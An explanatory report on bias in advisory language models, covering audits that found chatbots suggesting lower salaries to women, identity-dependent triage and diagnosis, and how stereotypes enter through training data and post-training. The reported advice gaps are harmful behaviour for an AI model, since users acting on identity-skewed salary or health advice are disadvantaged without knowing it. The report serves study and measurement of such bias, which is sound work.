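# Training data disclosure and bias mitigation requirements for advisory language models

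## What is an advisory language model, and how can its advice be biased?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. An advisory language model is one that people use to decide what to do, such as what salary to request, whether to see a doctor about a rash, or whether to leave a job. The term covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as products built for a single purpose, such as coaching people through a pay negotiation. The advice is biased when it changes with the user's sex, ethnicity or income even though nothing relevant to the question has changed.

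Salary advice is a simple example of this bias. Researchers asked a chatbot what starting salary two fictional medical specialists in Denver, a man and a woman, should request. It suggested $400,000 for the man and $280,000 for the woman. The researchers matched the profiles on education, experience and role and varied only the gender, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025). Women's Agenda's *AI chatbots often give gender biased salary advice* reported the example, and Evil HR Lady's *AI Tools Are Advising Women and Minorities to Ask for Lower Pay* (2025) identifies the model as OpenAI's o3.

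That gap is unusually wide. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, averaged the answers to 80,000 requests and found that all four models gave men higher figures than women, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model, although nothing in the requests called for different treatment.

### How a model is made, and where a stereotype can get in

A stereotype is a general association between a group and a trait, role or need, which the model applies to individuals regardless of their circumstances. A model can acquire stereotypes in several ways.

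Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions improve slightly. This procedure does not distinguish prejudice from grammar. If the text pairs "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", learning that pairing improves prediction, just as learning correct spelling does. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of several open models from successive points in training. Their bias benchmarks were fixed sets of sentence pairs, scored by how often a model rated the stereotyped version as more probable. In one small model, OLMo 2 1B, the score rose fastest within roughly the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills, and then levelled off.

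After pre-training, the model can continue a text but makes a poor adviser. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, then asks raters to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer often uses these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjusts the assistant toward answers that score well. If the raters preferred stereotyped answers, the assistant can become more likely to give them.

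In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined five highly ranked reward models. The leading ones favoured the anti-stereotyped sentence for race and religion, but the stereotyped one for gender and occupation. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. It is less clear how much of this bias reaches the finished assistant, because Yahia and colleagues saw only slight shifts in bias during post-training. But their models were small by commercial standards, and the companies behind the big chatbots do not publish the intermediate versions needed for such a comparison.

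The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the model to use, then adds instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. In the salary test of *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), an audit of five models, the system prompt was one sentence telling the model to advise on an upcoming negotiation. Real system prompts can run to pages and can introduce stereotypes, for example if a bank's prompt described its female customers as cautious with money. The system prompt can also hold the user's name or other personal details, and placing them there may increase bias. Neumann and colleagues (2025), whose work is discussed in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), measured more bias when the system prompt conveyed the user's identity than when the user's own message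 did.

Many chatbots also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to new ones. A remark in March about two jobs and a small child is then still present in June, when the same person asks about something else. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, first with no stored profile and then with the profile of a privileged or a disadvantaged user. Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, even though the correct answers were fixed and the profile should not have mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 91% correct to 80% with the privileged profiles and 77% with the disadvantaged ones, so most of the drop came from having any profile, and only about three points depended on which kind. The study also found differences by age and gender when three models recommended what an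 upset user should do.

### Explicit and implicit identity cues

All of this makes the advice differ between two users only if the conversation contains an identity cue, which is a signal of who is asking. The cue is explicit when someone states their identity ("I am a woman of 58") and implicit when a name, a pronoun or a way of writing suggests it. People give implicit cues without meaning to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how language models infer a user's background from subtle differences in wording and change their answers accordingly.

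The kind of cue affects the answer, sometimes in ways that are hard to make sense of. In one example, Weeber and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a yes-or-no health question. With no cue, the model answered yes. When the user stated a gender in the message, it answered no, regardless of the gender. When the user gave a name instead, it answered yes for men's names and no for women's and gender-neutral names. When the only cue was earlier conversation, it answered yes for everyone.

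They put 1,666 questions to seven models with six kinds of cue and collected more than ten million answers. Highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than implicit ones, and the choice of cue could change which groups appeared to fare worse. Tests that rely on stated identity may therefore overstate the differences ordinary users encounter, since few people state their ethnicity before asking a health question, while anyone past the first message has a conversation history. Implicit cues can still produce bias. Born and colleagues found a salary gap when candidates stated their gender, and again when only first names and pronouns indicated it.

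### Advising a person and deciding about one

The more familiar worry about biased software is about systems that make decisions about people, such as a hiring screen that rejects an application or a credit score that leads a lender to deny a loan. An advisory model makes a recommendation, and the person acts. Born and colleagues distinguish allocating opportunities differently from advising otherwise identical people to pursue different opportunities. The woman who asks for $280,000 has not been refused a higher amount, because she never asked for one.

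Whether a language model is advisory depends on how it is used, and the same model can be used both to advise and to decide. A recruiter might use a chatbot to rank five applicants, for example, while one of the applicants asks it how to prepare. The difference matters legally because some statutes attach duties to a "consequential decision", meaning one that materially affects access to work, credit, housing, health care or similar goods. It is not obvious that a suggestion to the applicant counts as such a decision.

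Bias in advice is also harder to detect than bias in screening. An employer that screens applications with software has a record of who applied and who got through, and can compare the men's results with the women's. A person who asks for advice sees only her own answer, and the bias shows only when that answer is compared with those given to other people. Her answer doesn't look wrong by itself, since a salary of $280,000 is a good one and a suggestion to ask about parental leave is sensible for plenty of people.

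Surveys suggest that few users are on the lookout. In a poll of 2,131 US adults that HR Dive reported in July 2026, more than three-quarters did not know that AI can give biased career and salary advice. Among those who had asked for such advice, 43% thought that their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the answer, though they had no obvious way to check. (The AI career company Ruth AI produced the report with The Harris Poll, and has a commercial interest in the subject.)

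The provider, the company that develops the model, can see much more. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of a million conversations, which automated tools sorted by topic. But the provider cannot tell from logs alone whether advice is biased, because the men and women who write in also differ in their jobs, ages and questions. Isolating the effect of identity requires a counterfactual audit, in which someone sends the model requests that differ only in an identity cue and compares the answers. The average difference between two groups is the advice gap. Anyone with access to the model can run such an audit, and academics with no inside knowledge used this method to measure the salary gaps. A gap is not necessarily unfair, since some personal facts ought to change the advice.

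### How many people ask

Asking AI for advice is now common among young people. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 82% had used it to look up information (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026).

The best figures for US adults concern health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. A quarter used chatbots to figure out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Overall, 34% used them for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a differently worded survey from February, found that 20% used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional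 support or advice. The wording explains at least part of the gap between 20% and 34%, so the gap isn't simply four months of growth. In the poll that HR Dive reported, one in three adults had asked AI about a salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate.

These are counts of people who have ever asked for advice, while records of conversations give an idea of how much of the traffic is advice. Anthropic reduced a million Claude conversations to about 639,000, one per user, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Health made up 27% of those, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. A conversation counted only if the person asked what they specifically should do in their own life, so a question about the usual pay for a job would not count, even from someone about to negotiate. Some users wrote that they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or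 afford a professional, so a biased answer may be the only one they get.

It is less certain whether people act on what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices carried incentives, which is a different test from asking people whether they took the advice.

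### Disclosure, testing, and the assumption that links them

A disclosure requirement obliges the developer to publish an account of what went into training. EU and California law already require a public description of this sort, called a training data summary. A bias requirement obliges someone to test for unfair differences, or to reduce them by changing the data, the training, the instructions or the outputs. Such changes are called bias mitigation. Tests can measure different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, sort the common test sets into ones about pronouns, stereotyped sentences, sentiment, sentence completion and question answering. A developer could run all of these without checking whether its model recommends different salaries to different people.

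Training data disclosure and bias mitigation can each be required without the other. Born and colleagues audited four leading models from the outside, without needing to know what was in the training data, and a developer could publish every document it trained on without ever testing an answer. People who argue for both requirements as a package assume that knowing the data helps to predict or correct the advice. The evidence for that assumption is mixed so far.

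Yahia and colleagues found that where a stereotyped pairing of words was more common in the training text, the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly. Someone could therefore, in principle, look for signs of bias in the data in advance. But the same researchers also compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training text, and those results make bias look much harder to predict. On one benchmark, a model trained on one large collection chose the stereotyped option 61% of the time, and a model trained on another did so 62% of the time. A blend with three-quarters of the second collection scored 63.5%, higher than either alone. The differences are small, but a reader with accurate descriptions of both collections would have expected the blend to score between them.

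Those scores also come from sentence pairs, and a recommendation about pay or a doctor's visit is several steps further from the training text. The raters' preferences, the deployer's instructions and the user's stored history all shape the recommendation, and an account of the pre-training text would cover none of them. Born and colleagues list pre-training data, post-training, system prompts and the way a model samples its answers as possible sources of the gap they measured, but they cannot determine from their audit which of these is responsible.

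## When is it unfair to advise people differently, and how is it measured?

A counterfactual audit resends a woman's question to a chatbot with a man's name on it, because nobody can observe what the chatbot would have told her had she been a man. The audit repeats this many times, and most of the work is making sure that only the name changes.

### The audit step by step

The auditor starts with a set of requests and holds constant everything that should affect the answer. For its salary questions, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* set the city to Denver and the year to 2024, and treated junior and senior posts separately. An earlier study had used the San Francisco Bay Area, where the technology industry inflates salaries.

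Test requests also have to leave room for judgement. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on 1,152 case descriptions, half of them unmistakable anorexia and half ambiguous. The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all of the clear cases, regardless of the patient's identity. They diagnosed it in 23.6% of the ambiguous cases on average. The patient's identity affected the diagnosis in these cases, so an audit that used only clear cases would have missed the bias.

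The auditor next chooses the identity cue. McCalla and colleagues changed only the opening description of the patient and left the clinical text identical. An auditor who uses names needs more than one for each group, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two per group. Some requests make no sense after the identity is swapped, so *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, left 22 of 9,368 cases out of the comparison, including pregnancy and prostate complaints.

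The auditor then sends both versions of each request in fresh conversations and turns each answer into a number. This could be a salary in dollars, or 1 for "see a doctor" and 0 for "wait". The advice gap is the average difference:

$$\text{advice gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i,a)-f(x_i,b)\right]$$

Here *x* is a request, *a* and *b* are the two identity cues, *f* is the number taken from the answer, and *n* is the number of requests. If *a* is a man's name, *b* is a woman's and *f* is a salary, a gap of 5,000 means the model suggests $5,000 more to men on average. McCalla and colleagues point out that this design shows that the cue caused the difference, but not why the model responded to it. A small gap also doesn't mean the advice is good, since a model that advises everyone equally badly has a gap of zero.

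### Counterfactual fairness

The principle behind these audits comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a decision fair toward an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

$$\Pr\left(\hat{Y}_{g}=y \mid z, g\right)=\Pr\left(\hat{Y}_{h}=y \mid z, g\right)$$

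for every output *y* and every other group *h*. Here *g* is the person's actual group and *z* is everything else observed about her. *Ŷ* is the output, and its subscript gives her group in the world under consideration. Background factors that her group does not influence stay the same in both worlds. The left side is the probability of a given output for this person as she is. The right side is the probability of the same output for the same person, had her group been different.

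This definition requires more than swapping a name. It requires a causal model, an explicit set of assumptions about what causes what, so that changing the group also changes everything that depends on it. Suppose a woman spent five years out of work raising children. An audit that replaces her name with a man's leaves the five-year break in place. But if her sex is part of the reason she took the break, her male counterpart might never have taken it. A model that suggests a lower salary because of the break would then pass the audit without meeting the definition.

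Kusner and colleagues use a similar example to explain why leaving group membership out of a model's inputs is not enough. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group without looking at ethnicity.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises a difficulty with these comparisons, because someone has to choose the alternative world and decide what stays the same in it, such as whether a woman's male counterpart would have entered the same profession. An audit avoids this choice by changing only the description of the user and keeping the other words fixed, which makes it a narrower test. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) accept that swapping a description tests whether a model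 responds to the description, not what would have happened to a different person. The narrower test is still useful for an advisory model because the text is the model's only information about the user.

### A consistent gap, or answers that merely change

Suppose four people ask a model whether to see a doctor, and the model answers each question twice, the second time with the user's sex changed. The answers in this table are invented.

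| Request | Answer to a man | Answer to a woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash for two weeks | See a doctor (1) | See a doctor (1) | 0 |
| Headache after a fall | See a doctor (1) | Wait (0) | +1 |
| Cough for a month | Wait (0) | See a doctor (1) | −1 |
| Sore knee | Wait (0) | Wait (0) | 0 |

The advice gap is zero, so the model has no directional bias, meaning that neither group does worse on average. But it has high sensitivity, meaning that its answers often change when the cue changes. Sensitivity is usually measured by the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ, which is 50% here.

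Real models can differ in the same way. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super changed its urgency rating in 43.8% of pairs, and it rated the woman as less urgent in about 48% of those, close to an even split. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12.0% of pairs, but it rated the woman as less urgent in roughly two-thirds of them. A hospital that compared only flip rates would choose DeepSeek-V3.1, even though it has the stronger bias against women.

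An average gap of zero can also hide two opposite biases. A model might refer too few women with chest pain and too many women with headaches, and the two errors would cancel out. The auditor therefore needs to measure the gap separately for each kind of request.

A model can also have a consistent bias that hardly ever changes its answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked models whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Rewriting the biography to be about a woman moved the model's internal score toward "nurse" by about half a unit. Since scores typically varied by 15 to 20 units, this almost never changed the answer. Answers in dollars reveal small shifts that yes-or-no answers miss.

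### Why each request has to be repeated

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 invented patient cases through a model ten times without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for whether to be cautious about prescribing a controlled drug, a question for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

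When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each case, leaving the same clinical details, Nemotron still changed its rating in 63.5% of pairs. Most of the 43.8% that looked like a reaction to gender could therefore have come from Nemotron rating the same clinical details inconsistently.

Comparing the flip rate with the floor does not settle whether a model is biased, however. Say a model tells 30% of men and 20% of women with the same symptom to see a doctor. Two answers to the same man will differ 42% of the time, and two answers to the same woman 32%, which averages 37%. An answer to a man and an answer to a woman will differ 38% of the time. A ten-point bias has raised the flip rate by a single point. In general, if *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a "yes" for the two groups,

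$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is the noise and the second is the square of the bias, so a small bias adds very little to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. The advice gap in this example would be the full ten points, but a single pair of answers can only give +1, 0 or −1. To learn how the model treats one particular request, the auditor has to send both versions many times and average the differences.

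If there are enough different requests, one answer to each version can be sufficient to test whether the answers favour one group overall. If the cue has no effect, each pair whose answers differ is equally likely to favour either group, so a lopsided count is evidence of bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues still recommend repeating every version, in random order, and reporting the noise separately for each kind of decision.

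Auditors sometimes try to avoid the problem by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. In the same study, this made three of four locally run models answer consistently, but a model reached through a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the audit measures. The model then always gives its likelier answer, so a cue that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% flips the result every time. Users of a deployed chatbot that samples its answers would barely notice that shift.

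Models react to almost any change of wording, and repetition doesn't remove this source of noise. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They also re-examined an earlier study of how models respond to a patient's gender and tone. Of 14 effects that exceeded random variation, 12 could not be distinguished from the effects of paraphrases that altered a similar amount of text. This test is strict because a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, so a cue that fails it may still have some effect.

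Large audits also produce chance findings. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the second part of their pain study. At the usual 5% threshold, about 69 would have looked significant even if no model had any bias. After they corrected for this, no comparison remained significant. But they also calculated that they could have missed real differences, because the first part's data on strong painkillers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

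### The case for identical treatment and the case against

A gap found in an audit, even one that is clearly not noise, is unfair only if the user's identity should have made no difference. Many tests assume that it should have made none. In their survey of fairness test sets, Zhang and colleagues describe counterfactual test sets as suited to situations in which identity should ideally have no influence.

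There is a good argument that career advice to equally qualified people shouldn't differ by gender. Born and colleagues argue that even if models favour flexible hours for women because women value them more on average, applying that average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination. Preferences also depend on circumstances, such as who is expected to look after the children. Born and colleagues cite research in which the difference between men's and women's preferences shrank once the long-term loss of pay was made clear.

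In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that treating groups identically is the wrong default in many other settings. The US draft has applied only to men, and a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not a baseball cap. A model that ignores such distinctions gives wrong answers. A model that never distinguished between groups could pass 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

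One study scored ten models on 16,000 new multiple-choice questions, half of which called for a distinction between groups and half of which did not. Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of correct distinctions divided by the total of correct distinctions and distinctions drawn where none is warranted. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 distinctions right and draws 200 unwarranted ones would score 0.6 on difference awareness and 0.75 on contextual awareness. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, which scored 0.95 or more on two popular fairness tests, seldom exceeded 0.75 on either measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being told to be unbiased, it answered that neither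 sex was.

These scores may understate the models' ability to recognize when group membership matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. They had models first judge whether group membership should matter, then answer. This method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, though that score does not account for distinctions the models invent.

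Both sets of experiments used questions about groups and did not test advice to a user. Some of the "correct" answers also rest on contested values, such as support for affirmative action. Wang and colleagues left out medical differences, which matter a lot for advice. Still, their examples make a persuasive case for the narrower claim that a model can be wrong to treat people alike.

### An accurate forecast can be poor advice

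Pay is harder, because the relevant difference may itself be unjust. Suppose employers in some field pay women 10% less than equally qualified men. If a model suggests a 10% lower target to a woman, it accurately forecasts what she will be offered. But she asked what to request, and her request affects the offer. Born and colleagues cite decades of evidence that people's expectations before a negotiation influence the outcome, so the lower target would help make the forecast come true.

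Kusner and colleagues make a related point about loans. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire a loan applicant, she is more likely to be unemployed and to default. A lender that predicts this correctly and refuses the loan adds to the harm caused by the employers' prejudice. Even a perfect predictor fails their definition of fairness here, because the outcome it predicts depends on her group.

If employers in a woman's field react badly when women ask for more, she might lose the job by asking for a high salary. The model could give her the same market rate it gives a man, explain how employers might respond, and leave the choice to her. Silently lowering the figure would be a poor response, because she can't weigh a risk she doesn't know about.

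### Which rule fits which request

Identical treatment is the right default for questions about what to aim for, such as a salary, a promotion or a career, when the answer should depend on the user's qualifications and wishes. If the advice depends on whether the user cares more about pay or flexible hours, the model can ask. Guessing from a name is therefore harder to justify for an advisory model than for a lender scoring a form, who cannot ask.

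The model should take group membership into account when the correct answer depends on it, as with eligibility for a benefit, a religious exemption or a risk in pregnancy. It should also do so when a user explicitly asks for a forecast ("what are women in this job usually offered?"), as long as it presents the figure as a forecast and not as a target.

Many health questions need both rules at once. If a user with chest pain mentions that she has no insurance, the advice should change on where to find affordable care but not on how urgently she needs it. Sex can legitimately affect urgency, but a difference may be justified in one direction and not the other. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in hospital at more than twice the rate of men the same age. Some of that excess may reflect worse care, but it gives no reason to treat a young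 woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's.

An auditor can decide in advance which differences in advice to accept. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed which direction of difference is clinically defensible for particular combinations of patient characteristic and medical decision. With such a list, an auditor can count as errors both unjustified differences and the absence of justified ones, such as a missing pregnancy warning.

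## How do stereotypes in training data get into a model?

An audit can show that a model suggests lower salaries to women, but not what caused it to. The likely source is the pre-training text, because a model that learns to predict text also learns which words tend to appear near each other, such as "nurse" and "she". This association becomes a stereotype when the model refers to a particular nurse as "she" without information about the nurse's gender.

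Traces of the training text remain visible inside the model. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, then searched its internal activity for 11 of the novels' themes. Gender and kinship were the most prominent. They did not train a second model on other books, so it is unclear whether these novels left stronger traces of gender than ordinary text would have.

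### Measuring which words go together

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *p(x)* is the share of passages that contain the word *x*, *p(y)* is the share that contain *y*, and *p(x,y)* is the share that contain both. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0. A PMI of 1 means the words appear together twice as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of 2 means four times as often.

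A hypothetical collection contains a million short passages. "She" appears in 100,000 of them, "he" in 200,000, "nurse" in 1,000 and "doctor" in 2,000.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Actual passages | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 100 | 400 | 2 |
| nurse, he | 200 | 100 | −1 |
| doctor, she | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| doctor, he | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Subtracting a word's PMI with "he" from its PMI with "she" shows how much more strongly the word is associated with one gender than the other. For "nurse" the difference is 3, so a passage with "she" is eight times (2³) as likely to contain "nurse" as a passage with "he".

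"Doctor" appears with "he" twice as often as with "she", but its difference in PMI is 0 because "he" is also twice as common in the whole collection. A model that learned this text well would still favour "he" in a sentence about a doctor. The difference in PMI therefore captures stereotypes about particular words, but not a general shortage of women in the text.

### Bias appears early in training

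Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved copies of open models to find out when models learn such associations. One of their two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion adjustable numbers, scored 46.1% before any training. It reached 58.1% about 7% of the way through pre-training and 59.7% at the end.

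A score of 50% only roughly indicates no preference. The untrained model had no information about any religion, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion. That figure must come from differences in how the sentences are built, such as their length or spelling. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level.

The researchers then compared the models' preferences with the training text. For each pair of sentences, they used PMI to calculate whether the group appeared more often near the stereotyped word or near its opposite, counting words up to 40 words apart. They adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. In the untrained models, PMI had no relation to the preferences. By step 2,000, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, the model's stereotyped preferences were stronger where the text paired the group more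 strongly with the stereotyped word. The same was true of Pythia 1B, which another developer trained on different text.

This correlation is consistent with models learning stereotypes from word pairings, but it does not prove that they do. Text that often puts "nurse" near "she" may also portray nurses as women in ways that a word count misses.

### Bias in sentences without gendered associations

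Word pairings in the training data don't fully explain gender bias in models. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that she's here" and "We appreciate that he's here". Every other word was about as strongly associated with "she" as with "he", measured by PMI, in the Pile, a large public text collection. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it rated neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs, and 22 of the 28 preferred "he" in the example.

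Belem and colleagues found this surprising, since nothing in the sentences suggests a man or a woman. The invented "doctor" figures partly explain it. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the whole collection, a model that has learned the text accurately will prefer "he" even next to neutral words, and so fail this test. This fits the results on the study's two older test sets, where the models consistently favoured "he". A developer could therefore remove every stereotyped pairing from the training text and still get a model that assumes people are men.

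### Changing the training text

If a model learns bias from its training text, changing that text should change how much bias it learns. Yahia and colleagues trained 25 models on different mixes of text. The models' scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark and from 59.4% to 63.7% on the StereoSet benchmark.

Some of that spread is due to chance. The researchers also tested ten smaller models trained on identical text but with different random seeds, which set a model's starting numbers and the order of its training text. These models' scores ranged over 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet, compared with 7.8 and 4.3 for the 25 models trained on different mixes. Part of the difference comes from group size, since 25 models would show a somewhat wider range than ten.

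Chance affects scores for single categories of bias even more. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, but CrowS-Pairs has only 72 such pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. A developer who reported a low score for one category might have got it by chance.

These are some of the changes to the text, with the resulting scores:

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
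|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, a broad public collection | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of instruction examples | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon+CC, a web collection | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline, another web collection | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the same filter | 57.3% | 62.9% |
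| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by a filter for educational text | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Each score has a margin of error of a little over two points either way. Removing Reddit made no clear difference overall. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one collection and lowered it for the other. One blend of two collections scored higher than either one alone, but by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

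The educational filter is the main exception. Keeping the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by that filter gave 55.4% on CrowS-Pairs, and keeping the top 3% gave 52.0%. The StereoSet score also fell, but only by about two points. Educational text may contain fewer stereotypes, or a model trained on so little everyday writing may learn fewer everyday associations of any kind, including useful ones. FineWeb-Edu, a separate collection of educational web text, produced an unremarkable 57.2%, so readers could not predict the score from a description such as "filtered for educational content".

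### From the text to the output

A sentence-pair score does not show whether the model's own writing is more or less skewed than its training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the same family. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published both the model and its training data, Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

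Researchers looked up 220 occupations in Dolma, using a sample of 100,000 documents for each, and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%. For most occupations, women made up a smaller share in the text than in the US workforce.

They then had the model continue phrases such as "On a typical day, the engineer" and sorted the results by gender, discarding any that mentioned both genders or neither. With two further versions of the model, this produced more than three million texts. The change from data to output is

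$$\text{change}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_i-d_i\right)$$

where *dᵢ* is women's share for occupation *i* in the training text, *mᵢ* is their share in the model's output, and *n* is the number of occupations. For the base model, meaning the model before post-training, the average was −8.5 percentage points. An occupation with 30% women in the text would typically come out with about 21%. Bias amplification is the name for this effect, in which the output is more skewed than the data.

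Thaler and colleagues tried four sampling methods and found that the choice made little difference to amplification. In principle it could matter, since a model that always chose the most likely word would turn a 70% majority into 100%. Part of the 8.5 points may come from the study's methods. The researchers counted gendered words within sentences in Dolma but classified whole texts in the output, and their prompts may not resemble typical sentences about those jobs.

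### When the text misrepresents the world

A biased model does not necessarily reflect reality, although people sometimes defend it by saying that it does. Age is a good test of this defence because official statistics record it. According to the US census, men and women in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. Yet Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year studied, but Google Images showed the men as older.

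The same association appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with old age (correlation 0.87).

The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 male and female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Nature Asia, and gave them less experience, according to Stanford (2025). When it rated the CVs, it scored older men higher.

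Language models learn from text, so the images cannot be the direct source of the distortion in the models. The study shows the same distortion in both but doesn't trace it from one to the other. It does suggest that even without a stereotype about pay, a model that assumes a woman is younger and less experienced than she is might recommend a lower salary for that reason alone, at least if she hasn't stated her age and experience.

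### What post-training changes

Post-training had a large effect in the study by Thaler and colleagues. After training on example conversations, OLMo 7B gave women a share 10.5 points higher than in Dolma. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, the gap grew to 27.1 points. The final model was about as far from an even split as Dolma, but it over-represented women in most occupations. The researchers gave the base model phrases to continue but asked the two post-trained versions to describe a person, so some of the increase could come from the change of task.

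In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar shift in OLMo 3, a newer model. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender, then used a second model to classify the worker's gender in each story. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example conversations, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. If half the workers in the base model's stories had been women, the last figure would correspond to 76%.

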